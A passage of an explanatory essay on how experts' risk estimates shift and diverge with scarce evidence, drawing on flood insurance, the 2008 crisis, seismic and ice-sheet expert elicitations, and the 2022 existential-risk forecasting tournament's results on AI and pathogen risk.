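Some of what looks like forgetting may come from people moving house. After the first rise, insurance fell back quickly in growing communities, where more residents were newcomers who hadn't seen the earlier floods, but stayed fairly level in shrinking ones. However, if newcomers were basing their estimates on a few recent years, counties with a lot of people moving in should have reacted more strongly to a flood, and they did not. The insurance records are also totals for each community, so Gallagher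 couldn't tell whether people who cancelled their policies had stopped worrying or sold the house.

He concludes that learning with forgetting or incomplete information fits the data best, but acknowledges that availability is also consistent with the data. He rules out the possibility that residents dropped their insurance a few years after each disaster because their towns had built flood defences. Most large flood-control projects were finished before 1980, and the repeated rise and decline in insurance would make little sense if the first flood had led to effective protection.

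### An extreme event that stays in the data

People can learn about floods repeatedly, since the median county in Gallagher's data had three in 18 years. The financial collapse of 2008, by contrast, had no equal in American data since the Second World War. Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2020), in *The Tail That Wags the Economy*, argue that such an event can change beliefs almost permanently because people have so few other extreme events to learn from.

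People in their model don't know how likely economic shocks of different sizes are, so they estimate the probabilities from past data. They use a kernel density estimate, which is in effect a smoothed histogram:

estimated density at x = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xₛ)

Here n is the number of past observations, xₛ is the shock in year s, and K is a narrow bell curve. The estimate is the average of these curves, one centred on each past year's shock. Kozlowski and colleagues chose this method because it estimates the likelihood of extremes from the data. Assuming that shocks follow a normal distribution would have ruled out frequent extremes from the start.

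An ordinary year barely changes the estimate because it adds one curve to the dozens already in the middle of the distribution. But an extreme year's curve falls where there were none, so it accounts for the entire estimate in that region. No year between 1950 and 2007 had a shock like those of 2008 and 2009. By the end of 2009, two of the 60 curves were far out in the tail, which implies about one such year in 30. If the next 30 years were all ordinary, the crisis years would still make up two out of 90, or one in 45, and people would be less worried than in 2009 but far more worried than in 2007.

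In a similar exercise, Kozlowski and colleagues simulated many possible futures up to 2039. When they drew the future shocks from the distribution that people had estimated in 2009, the average estimate in 2039 was almost identical to the 2009 estimate. If people expected to be less worried in 2039, they would already have a reason to be less worried now, so their best guess about their later belief must be close to their present one. Some simulated futures include another crisis, which raises the estimate and offsets its decline in the others. When the shocks come from the calmer distribution that people had estimated in 2007, the fear of a crisis fades, though very slowly. So the change is permanent only on average over the futures that people consider possible.

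The limited data available agree with the model. An index of how much investors fear a very large fall in American shares, based on option prices, stayed high until at least 2014, although ordinary measures of market uncertainty had fallen back. Internet searches for "financial crisis" also stayed above their earlier level. But these data cover only about five years after the crisis, and flood insurance is still above normal five years after a flood, so the evidence can't yet distinguish a lasting change in beliefs from slow forgetting. Much of the persistence in the model comes from its assumption that people never forget anything.

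Everyone in the model also uses the same method on the same data, so they never disagree. Real economists may start their records at different dates, and then an extreme event can narrow the gap between their estimates. Suppose one economist counts from 1950 and another from 1929, and the longer record contains four crisis years, all in the 1930s. In 2007, the first would estimate the yearly risk of a crisis at 0/58, or 0%, and the second at 4/79, or 5.1%. After crisis years in 2008 and 2009, their estimates would be 2/60 and 6/81, or 3.3% and 7.4%, so the gap falls from 5.1 to 4.1 percentage points. It shrinks far more in log odds, because the first economist no longer puts the risk at zero. The engineers moved apart after the accident because they had started with equal estimates but unequal confidence, whereas these economists had disagreed about whether a crisis could happen at all, and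 the event largely settled that disagreement.

### What a change in the average can hide

Gallagher's study and the model of the financial crisis both describe how beliefs change on average, and an average can't show whether people disagree more than before. Suppose ten experts all put a risk at 1% and a disaster raises their average estimate to 3%. They may all have moved to 3%, in which case they still agree, or five may have moved to 5% while the other five stayed at 1%, which leaves a gap of four percentage points.

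Insurance figures have the same limitation. If one household in ten had flood insurance before a flood, a 9% rise in policies means that fewer than one household in a hundred changed its decision. Every household may have become slightly more worried, which persuaded the few that were already close to buying, or a few households may have become much more worried while the rest didn't change their views.

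The average forecast and the spread of forecasts may return to normal at different times. In the winter of 2001–02, economists' disagreement had returned to normal, but their average forecast had not yet recovered. A survey taken only in October would have suggested that the attacks had caused deep disagreement, while one taken only the following summer would have found little sign of it. After an extreme event, beliefs about the risk of another one may follow the opposite pattern. The average can settle at a higher level within months, while a difference in confidence like the engineers' keeps individual estimates apart for generations.

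Surveying the same people before and after an event could also help separate Bayesian learning from availability. If people are learning, those who were least sure beforehand should revise their estimates most, and the formula for the engineers predicts by how much. If they are relying on availability, revisions should depend more on how much of the event each person saw or read about. The first survey would have to collect full probability distributions, because people who have just watched a disaster may not remember how sure they were before it.

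## Earthquake and ice-sheet estimates from short records

Seismologists and glaciologists often ask experts for full probability distributions because their records are too short to provide them. The great earthquakes near New Madrid, Missouri, struck in 1811 and 1812, before anyone had instruments to measure them. Scientists have measured whole ice sheets continuously only since 1992. In both fields, researchers have asked experts about the same risk more than once, which makes it possible to check whether the estimates changed because of new evidence or a new way of asking.

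### Two studies of the same nuclear plants

In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the government, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), working for electric utilities, separately estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Both estimated how likely the ground at each plant was to shake harder than a given level in any one year.

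To work this out, experts first divide the region into zones where earthquakes might start. They estimate how often earthquakes of each size happen in each zone, and how large the largest could be. Finally, they use an attenuation model, which describes how shaking weakens with distance, to estimate what each earthquake would do at the plant. Then they add up the zones:

yearly rate of strong shaking = Σ (yearly rate of earthquakes in zone i × chance that one shakes the plant that hard)

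Differences between experts multiply in this calculation. Suppose there is only one zone. One expert expects a sizeable earthquake there every 500 years and gives each one a 2% chance of shaking the plant harder than its design allows, which works out to once in 25,000 years. If another expert expects such earthquakes twice as often and puts the chance at 10%, the result is once in 2,500 years.

The second expert may agree with the first about the typical shaking and give that 10% only because he is less sure. Engineers usually assume that the natural logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve. If the plant can withstand 2.8 times the typical shaking from such an earthquake, the chance of exceeding that limit is 2% when the curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10% when it has a standard deviation of 0.8.

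The NRC, the US nuclear safety regulator, later wrote that individual experts within each study differed significantly, as did the mean hazard estimates of the two studies. One of Livermore's ground-motion experts, known only as AE5, had a particularly large influence on its results. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, part of a standard that the US Department of Energy issued in 1992, Livermore recognised that AE5's input could dominate the upper end of those results, especially for plants built on rock. Two critics questioned how AE5 had used ground-motion data from the western states to build a model for the eastern ones.

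A single expert's high estimate can raise the mean far above the median. If four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth expert puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times as high.

The same document warns that EPRI's study may have made the opposite mistake by understating the uncertainty about attenuation, which made its results less reliable below about the 15th percentile and above about the 85th. So the gap between the studies could have come from one outlying expert in the other study and too little uncertainty in EPRI's, even if neither group knew more than the other about eastern earthquakes.

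Scarce evidence still mattered because it left the experts free to choose different models. DOE's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Draft New Production Reactor Probabilistic Seismic Hazard* (1992), from the same standard, describes a comparison of both studies' attenuation models with measurements of shaking in the eastern states, and several of the models fitted. A short eastern record can't settle whether western earthquakes are a good reference class for eastern ones.

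*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for 69 Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1993) explains that the laboratory later questioned its seismicity and ground-motion experts again to improve their estimates of uncertainty. As the bell-curve example shows, a revision like this can change the estimated hazard severalfold even if no new earthquakes have occurred.

### Asking experts to represent their whole field

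In the mid-1990s, the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to decide how such studies should use experts. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), is known for the procedure named after the committee. After reviewing past studies, the committee concluded that their results commonly differed because of how the studies were run rather than because of technical disagreements, so most of its advice is about how to work with experts. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, from a review of the report, says its central theme is how to elicit and combine expert opinion, with much less on how to calculate a hazard.

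The procedure has four levels of increasing cost and complexity. At the lowest level, a small team weighs the published models. At the highest, a panel of experts weighs them in a series of workshops, where a facilitator makes the experts explain their own reasoning and challenge each other's. Experts may argue for their own models during the workshops, but they must give their final judgements as evaluators. An evaluator's distribution should cover the range of views that informed colleagues could defend, with more weight on the better-supported ones.

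The main reason for this rule is that the answer from a panel of advocates depends on who was invited. Suppose that, of the two estimates in the example above, nine in ten seismologists favour 1 in 100,000 and the rest favour 1 in 1,000. A randomly chosen panel of five has a 59% chance of including nobody from the minority, in which case it will report a mean of 1 in 100,000. A panel with one member from the minority will report 1 in 4,800. But if every member gives 90% of the weight to the lower estimate and 10% to the higher one, any panel will report about 1 in 9,200.

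The rule also turns disagreement between experts into uncertainty within each expert's distribution. When each distribution covers the competing models, the experts can agree closely while the pooled distribution stays as wide as the field's real differences. Experts in a SSHAC study may therefore agree only because they followed their instructions, so a narrow spread between them isn't a sign that seismologists have settled anything.

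This works only if experts judge their colleagues' views fairly. If all five underrate the minority's model, they will agree on a hazard estimate that is too low, and because they agree, nobody looking at their answers will see the problem.

### Two estimates of melting ice

The same research group twice asked experts how much melting and sliding ice from the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) used answers from 13 experts in 2012. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) drew on two workshops with 22 experts in 2018.

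Each expert gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity. To weight the experts, the researchers tested them on questions with known answers, such as how much ice Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in a particular year. About one true answer in ten should fall outside the range between an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. Experts who did well on this test and gave reasonably narrow ranges got more weight, and those who scored below a threshold got none.

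| Experts questioned in | Warming by 2100 | Median rise (cm) | 5th–95th percentile (cm) | Width (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 3.5 °C | 29 | 10–84 | 74 |
| 2018 | 2 °C | 26 | 3–81 | 78 |
| 2018 | 5 °C | 51 | 7–178 | 171 |

The 2018 range for 2 °C of warming is slightly wider than the 2012 range for 3.5 °C. Averaging the widths for the two 2018 scenarios gives a crude estimate for 3.5 °C of about 125 cm, which is 70% wider than in 2012. This understates the change in one respect, because the 2012 experts had to allow for uncertainty about future warming, while the 2018 experts took the warming as given, which should have narrowed their ranges.

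The comparison is still loose, as Bamber and colleagues acknowledge. In 2012, experts estimated the rate of sea-level rise in 2100, and the researchers converted this into a total by assuming that the rate would increase steadily from 2010. In 2018, experts estimated the totals directly, starting from 2000.

### How new evidence widened the range

Between the two studies, glaciologists gained six more years of satellite data and much better computer models. Bamber and colleagues think this progress probably widened the range, an effect they call negative learning. The models had begun to include processes that could speed up ice loss, such as marine ice cliff instability, in which the floating shelves that hold back a glacier break up and leave a cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight, exposing another behind it. Studies of past warm periods had also suggested that Antarctica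 was more sensitive than glaciologists had thought, and both ice sheets kept losing ice.

Suppose a glaciologist expects sea level to rise 30 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm and a 95th percentile of 46 cm. She then reads about a process she had never considered, which would add 80 cm if it is real. She gives it a 20% chance of being real. Her median rises only from 30 to 33 cm, but her 95th percentile rises from 46 to 117 cm.

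The engineers measuring the sinking dam grew more certain with each reading because they already knew everything that could be happening and had only one number to estimate. The glaciologist's evidence, however, gave her another possibility to consider.

If she had allowed for unknown processes from the start, she should have expected the evidence to narrow her range. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule:

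variance before the evidence = average variance after it + variance of the possible new estimates

The last term can't be negative, so evidence can't widen a person's distribution on average, though surprising enough evidence can widen it in a particular case. When a whole field's ranges widen, either the evidence was surprising or the earlier ranges were too narrow. Ranges are especially likely to be too narrow in a field with a short record, because its experts have had few chances to be proved wrong.

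Ice cliffs are only part of the explanation. In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found that the processes contributing most to the 2018 ranges for this century were surface melting in Greenland and the loss of the ice shelves that hold back West Antarctica's glaciers. At 2 °C of warming, Greenland's meltwater alone had a 90% range from almost nothing to 36 cm. This surprised the researchers, because surface melting is considered one of the better-understood processes. But when modellers gave several models identical climate data for 1980 to 2012, the amount of meltwater still varied by a factor of three.

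Experts also came to agree about the cause of Greenland's ice loss while becoming less sure of its consequences. In 2012 they were very uncertain whether the recent loss was a lasting trend or a natural fluctuation, but 18 of the 22 experts in 2018 attributed Greenland's accelerating losses largely or entirely to outside forces such as a warming climate. Yet the range for Greenland, once the narrowest of the three ice sheets, now had an upper limit comparable to West Antarctica's. The experts remained divided over the cause of West Antarctica's losses, with seven favouring natural variability, seven favouring outside forces and eight giving them equal weight.

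### Wider ranges or wider disagreement

The widths in the table come from pooled distributions, so they could have grown because each expert became less sure, because the experts moved apart, or both. The two studies don't separate these causes. A process like ice-cliff collapse could easily have both effects. Suppose a sceptical colleague starts with the same estimate as the glaciologist above but gives the new process only a 3% chance. Their medians are still close, at 30 cm for him and 33 cm for her, but his 95th percentile is 50 cm and hers is 117 cm.

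Experts already disagreed in this way in their 2012 answers. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed those answers with equal weight for every expert and estimated the spread between experts at each percentile. The interquartile range was 25 to 51 cm for the median rise and 38 to 77 cm for the 95th percentile. They conclude that consensus declines rapidly towards the high end, which is true in centimetres. However, the upper quartile is about twice the lower one in both cases, so the experts' relative disagreement was about the same for the median as for the 95th percentile.

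De Vries and van de Wal also put the 95th percentile at 53 cm instead of 84 cm. They argued that a few experts with very high estimates also happened to have high weights, much as AE5 dominated the upper end of Livermore's results. They also showed how much the result depends on the curve fitted to the experts' answers. When they kept the original weights but changed the curve's lower limit, the 95th percentile was 117 cm.

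In reply, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, object that the alternative method amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, which can hide the disagreement it is supposed to preserve. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 20 cm and another's is 80 to 100 cm, averaging the percentiles gives 40 to 60 cm, which lies outside both experts' ranges. They tested this kind of averaging on 33 expert panels, and in 18 of them the resulting ranges failed a standard test of accuracy.

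This is a good argument against the figure of 53 cm, but it doesn't make the experts any less divided. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke describe the equally weighted results as reflecting the variety of the experts' judgements, though they add that the experts had not split into two camps with non-overlapping ranges. The test questions also have limits, because an expert who knows how unsure to be about Iceland's glaciers in a past year may not know how unsure to be about the collapse of an ice sheet, which nobody has observed.

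Bamber and Aspinall had already asked nearly all the same people the same questions in 2010, and comparing the two surveys gives the best clue to how the disagreement developed. Over the next two years, the pooled upper limit for West Antarctica's contribution in 2100 rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year, while the central estimate hardly changed. Bamber and Aspinall attribute the longer upper tail of the overall estimate to a few experts who had changed their views. If only a few raised their upper limits, disagreement at the high end probably grew, unless those few had started out below the others.

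In 2018, only eight of the 22 experts received any weight in the main results, so the published range can't show how far apart all 22 were. The experts saw provisional results on the second day of each workshop and could revise their answers, but few did, so discussion doesn't seem to have brought their views closer together. By Aumann's argument about people who share a prior, this suggests that their disagreement came more from different priors or interpretations than from private evidence, though two days may not be long enough for glaciologists to share everything they know.

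### How much of the change was method

The weights given to experts can affect an ice-sheet estimate as much as AE5 affected Livermore's earthquake estimate. Before the 2018 experts gave their estimates, the researchers told them about a trial in which nine experts estimated sea-level rise by 2100 with 3 °C of warming. The 95th percentile was 112 cm with equal weights and 72 cm with weights based on the test questions.

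Differences in method are less likely to explain why the range grew between the two studies, because both used test questions to set the weights. The later study did include more careful questions about whether bad outcomes would happen together, for example whether very fast melting in Greenland would make very fast sliding there more likely. Bamber and colleagues estimate that this raised their figures by roughly 15%, far less than the increase in the range's width. Experts' answers also don't seem to vary much at random between surveys, since the overall distributions from 2010 and 2012 were almost identical apart from the upper tail. The change of panel is harder to rule out, because a different group of experts might have given wider ranges even in 2012.

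A separate survey makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300*, repeated a survey from five years earlier on total sea-level rise, including the part caused by water expanding as it warms. Upper estimates and uncertainty increased here too, and the experts' written answers suggest that recent studies of ice cliffs were the reason. At least one change was small. The estimated chance of a rise above 98 cm by 2100 under high emissions went from 42% to 45%. Both figures are far above the 17% implied by the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body.

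Much of the gap between the two earthquake estimates came from how each study handled its experts, and Livermore could revise its figures by questioning its experts again. Questioning the glaciologists a second time in 2012 would probably not have produced the 2018 range, because the studies that seem to have changed many experts' minds did not exist yet.

Some of that evidence has since weakened. In the first computer simulation to include ice-cliff collapse, Antarctica added 105 cm to sea level by 2100, but in the latest version that Bamber and colleagues cite, from 2021, even the 95th percentile is only 60 cm. Other researchers dispute whether the process matters for today's ice sheet. A field's range of estimates can therefore widen when someone proposes a new process and narrow again as others test it, and experts surveyed in between will be at their least certain.

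More recent work suggests that the range could narrow first for the next few decades. ICCI's *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans* (2026) summarises a study, published in June, that used observations and several ice-sheet models. The study found that the current rate of Antarctic ice loss strongly predicts the continent's contribution to sea level until about 2055, whether emissions are high or low. After that, instabilities could dominate, and the current rate becomes a much poorer predictor. This implies that a few decades of measurements may be enough for glaciologists to largely agree about 2050 while still disagreeing widely about 2100, though the study did not survey experts.

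## The 2022 tournament on existential risks

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the same people about natural disasters, epidemics, nuclear war and AI. Their answers can be used to check whether experts disagree more about risks with less evidence. The earthquake and ice-sheet studies can't be used this way because each dealt with only one kind of risk.

### How the tournament worked

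The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these numbers the other way round, but her own table has answers from 88 superforecasters.)

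*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions. They first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters. FRI later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams debated again before their members gave new individual forecasts. Each team also wrote a shared document with its best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones.

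The organisers could not pay people for accurate forecasts about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. FRI used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for every question about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. If the experts' median turns out to be 3%, someone who predicted 4% scores better than someone who predicted 10%, whatever their own forecasts of the risk. FRI also gave prizes for good written arguments.

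The two groups differed in more than their expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk. According to a passage from the full report, quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about these risks. The experts had probably thought more about the subject, but many may have chosen it because they were already worried.

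### Five risks with different amounts of evidence

Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and historians have centuries of records of epidemics. By 2022, nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years, and one country had used them in one war. By Williams's account, no bioweapon has killed 100,000 people, and AI had not caused a disaster near that scale. If scarce evidence widens disagreement, the gap between the groups should grow roughly in that order, from asteroids to AI, although the order in the middle is debatable.

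The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk by 2100, with the experts' figure first. "Experts" are specialists in the risk being estimated. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Gap (points) | Ratio | Extinction | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, non-biological | – / 0.05% | – | – | – / 0.0043% | – | – |
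| Natural pathogens | 0.85% / 1% | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.01% / 0.0018% | 0.008 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear war | – / 4% | – | – | 0.55% / 0.074% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% / 0.8% | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1% / 0.01% | 0.99 | 100 |
| AI | 12% / 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 | 3% / 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |

For non-biological causes and nuclear war, Hadshar lists only the superforecasters' medians, so dashes mark the missing expert figures. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction comes from another comment on FRI's announcement.

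In percentage points, the gaps that can be calculated grow in exactly the expected order, for both catastrophe and extinction. The ratios grow in that order for catastrophe but not for extinction, because engineered pathogens divided the groups far more than AI did. (Log odds give the same order as the ratios.)

The result in percentage points is weaker than it looks, because the gap between two estimates can't be larger than the higher one. If the experts had given eight times the superforecasters' estimate for every kind of extinction, the gap would still be widest for AI, at 2.7 points, and narrowest for natural pathogens, at 0.013 points. Ratios avoid this problem, and they show that the two groups disagreed hardly more about AI extinction than about nuclear extinction, despite the difference in evidence.

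The ratio of 100 for engineered pathogens depends on very few people. FRI kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared that discussing them might give people dangerous ideas. It asked these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without written arguments. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and only seven the second, so the experts' median is the fourth-highest of seven answers.

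Comparing catastrophe with extinction from the same cause is probably a fairer test, since the respondents are largely the same and extinction is further from anything in the historical record. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' is higher for extinction in all three cases that can be checked. It rises from 0.85 to 5.6 for natural pathogens, from 3.8 to 100 for engineered pathogens and from 5.6 to 7.9 for AI. This supports the idea that disagreement grows as evidence gets thinner, at least when disagreement is measured as a ratio.

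But it doesn't hold for smaller disasters. One question in the main tournament was about a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, which is closer to events in the historical record. The experts' median was 8.14% and the superforecasters' was 3.63%, a larger gap than for a natural catastrophe, both in percentage points and as a ratio. Some of this may come from the different set of respondents, who had also debated the question.

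Even with centuries of records on such epidemics, teams disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old statistics. Most put the historical risk at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of an epidemic by 2100. Others went as low as 0.1% or as high as 0.5%, which would imply 7.5% and 32%. Most teams then lowered their estimates to allow for modern medicine. For bioweapons, some wanted to include attempted or suspected attacks, but most counted only attacks that would have met the question's criteria, which usually gave them a base rate of zero.

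Scott Alexander, reviewing the results on his blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded that the groups agreed where there were clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened. His best example is global warming, on which their forecasts were very similar. Both groups also expected about two more international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But Alexander also counts the estimates of 8% and 4% for a large natural epidemic as agreement, because both seem reasonable given the record. Both are reasonable, but one is still more than twice the other.

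The biorisk experts were more worried about engineered pathogens than the superforecasters, yet they did not consistently expect more of the events that might lead to disaster. They expected 0.5 laboratory escapes causing over 1,000 deaths by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 0.68. They expected more bioweapon attacks on that scale (3.4 compared with 2), but their median for attacks killing over 100,000 people was zero. The superforecasters expected 0.038 such attacks by non-state groups and 0.15 by states. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their estimates of the overall risk with those of its parts, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the first explanation is right, better evidence about laboratories and weapons programmes would do little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

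### AI risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100

The groups also estimated the risk from AI by three different dates. Whether they disagreed more about the distant future depends on the scale.

| By | Catastrophe (experts / superforecasters) | Gap (points) | Ratio | Extinction (experts / superforecasters) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% / 0.01% | 0.34 | 35 | 0.02% / 0.0001% | 0.02 | 200 |
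| 2050 | 5% / 0.73% | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.1% / 0.03% | 1.1 | 37 |
| 2100 | 12% / 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 | 3% / 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |

The gap in percentage points has to start small and will tend to grow, because a disaster by 2030 also counts as one by 2100, so both groups' estimates rise with the date. The ratios fall steeply, probably because the groups disagreed about timing. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, while superforecasters gave it 1%. AGI here means AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Nearly everyone, by Alexander's reading, thought AGI fairly likely by 2100, so their disagreement about when it would arrive matters less over the longer period.

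The ratio of 200 is also the least reliable number in the table. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001% is one in a million, and people are bad at telling such small probabilities apart. When FRI surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants would be less affected by the format, but nobody tested them.

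The two medians don't show how much the experts disagreed with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. For the superforecasters, it ran from almost zero to 1%. The AI experts' interquartile range was about 12 percentage points, more than four times the gap between the groups' medians. If evidence about AI were enough to settle the question, the people who knew most of it should have agreed more closely.

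### Why discussion changed so little

After months of argument, few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Alexander adds that in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few of them whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and they mostly didn't. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over about the same period. Metaculus users choose whether to take part, though, so the group may have changed as AI became famous.

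Estimates changed most clearly on pathogens, which FRI had kept out of the debate. Between the two surveys, both groups cut their estimates of the risk of extinction from natural pathogens by about a factor of ten. The superforecasters did the same for engineered pathogens, while the experts' estimate rose slightly, so the ratio between the groups' estimates on that question must have started well below its final value of 100. Dropouts don't explain these changes, because Williams found the same pattern among people who answered both surveys.

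The groups may have still disagreed about AI after four months of discussion because they had different priors or interpretations, as Aumann's argument suggests, or because they hadn't shared much of what they knew. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, complained in an account quoted by Alexander that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. He wanted to focus on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants blamed slow exchanges of written comments and said that people put in less effort as time went on. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

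Field found some support for the idea that experts disagree because they know different things. In his survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. The survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to learn them. McCluskey's account suggests that the tournament gave participants little chance to learn the arguments.

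A survey after the tournament shows that the groups would still have disagreed if they had known when AGI would arrive. Among those who answered, the median estimates of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 2% for experts and 0.225% for superforecasters. When FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070, the estimates rose to 6% and 1%, so the ratio fell only from about 9 to 6. Extending the deadline to 2200 lowered the ratio further, to 2.3, with estimates of 7% and 3%. This suggests that the superforecasters expected a disaster to take much longer, if it came at all.

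The dispute extended beyond AI, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear war. Facts about computer chips or learning algorithms would not make most people think nuclear war more likely, so differing prior beliefs about how fragile civilisation is would explain the pattern better. The correlation may also arise because some people habitually write 5% for an unlikely event where others write 0.1%.

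### Different priors or a search for confirmation

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation for the lack of movement. Participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is safer when they can't be proved wrong for decades. The lack of movement would be more puzzling if they had been Bayesians patiently weighing faint clues about the distant future. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

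Yet Bayesians with different priors wouldn't necessarily have converged. Extinction is a single event, so evidence that both groups interpret in the same way leaves the gap in log odds unchanged and can widen the gap in percentage points. Only decisive evidence would make them agree, and neither side had any. The groups should still have moved in the same direction. They hardly moved, so either the arguments were weak evidence or people ignored them.

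Participants could also treat the other group's forecasts as evidence, since people should move towards the estimate of someone they think is well informed. But superforecasters had reason to discount the experts' forecasts if they suspected that the experts had chosen their field because they were worried, and experts had reason to discount the superforecasters' forecasts if they suspected that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. The tournament could not show which group was right.

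Different priors can also explain why the worried participants made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. Forecasters have enough evidence about next year's AI systems to outweigh their priors, but too little about 2100. Such disagreement can persist even where feedback is fairly quick, since some forecasters of US growth are persistently more optimistic or pessimistic than others.

The worried participants' mistake about other people's views is harder to explain by priors alone. People who know nothing about what others think can reasonably use their own opinion as a clue, but these participants had read other people's forecasts for months and should have had better clues. But if both sides had been filtering the evidence, mixed arguments should have driven them further apart, and on AI they stayed roughly where they were. Different priors seem enough to explain most of what happened,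 though some people may also have been looking for confirmation. An experiment could test this by giving people the same mixed evidence and randomly assigning them questions that resolve in one year or in fifty. Only the search for confirmation predicts that people would handle the evidence worse on the fifty-year questions.

### What the first results revealed

By 2025, FRI knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each part of a question separately. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

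| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results clearly aren't independent, since the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. If they were, they would multiply the odds that the experts had the better picture of AI progress by about 65, but a factor between two and ten is more sensible. That is still real evidence about the speed of progress. However, the groups disagreed about extinction even when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, so faster progress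 should raise both groups' estimates without resolving the rest of their disagreement.

The experts did no better outside AI. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology, and in two cases the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own field were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that trends would continue.

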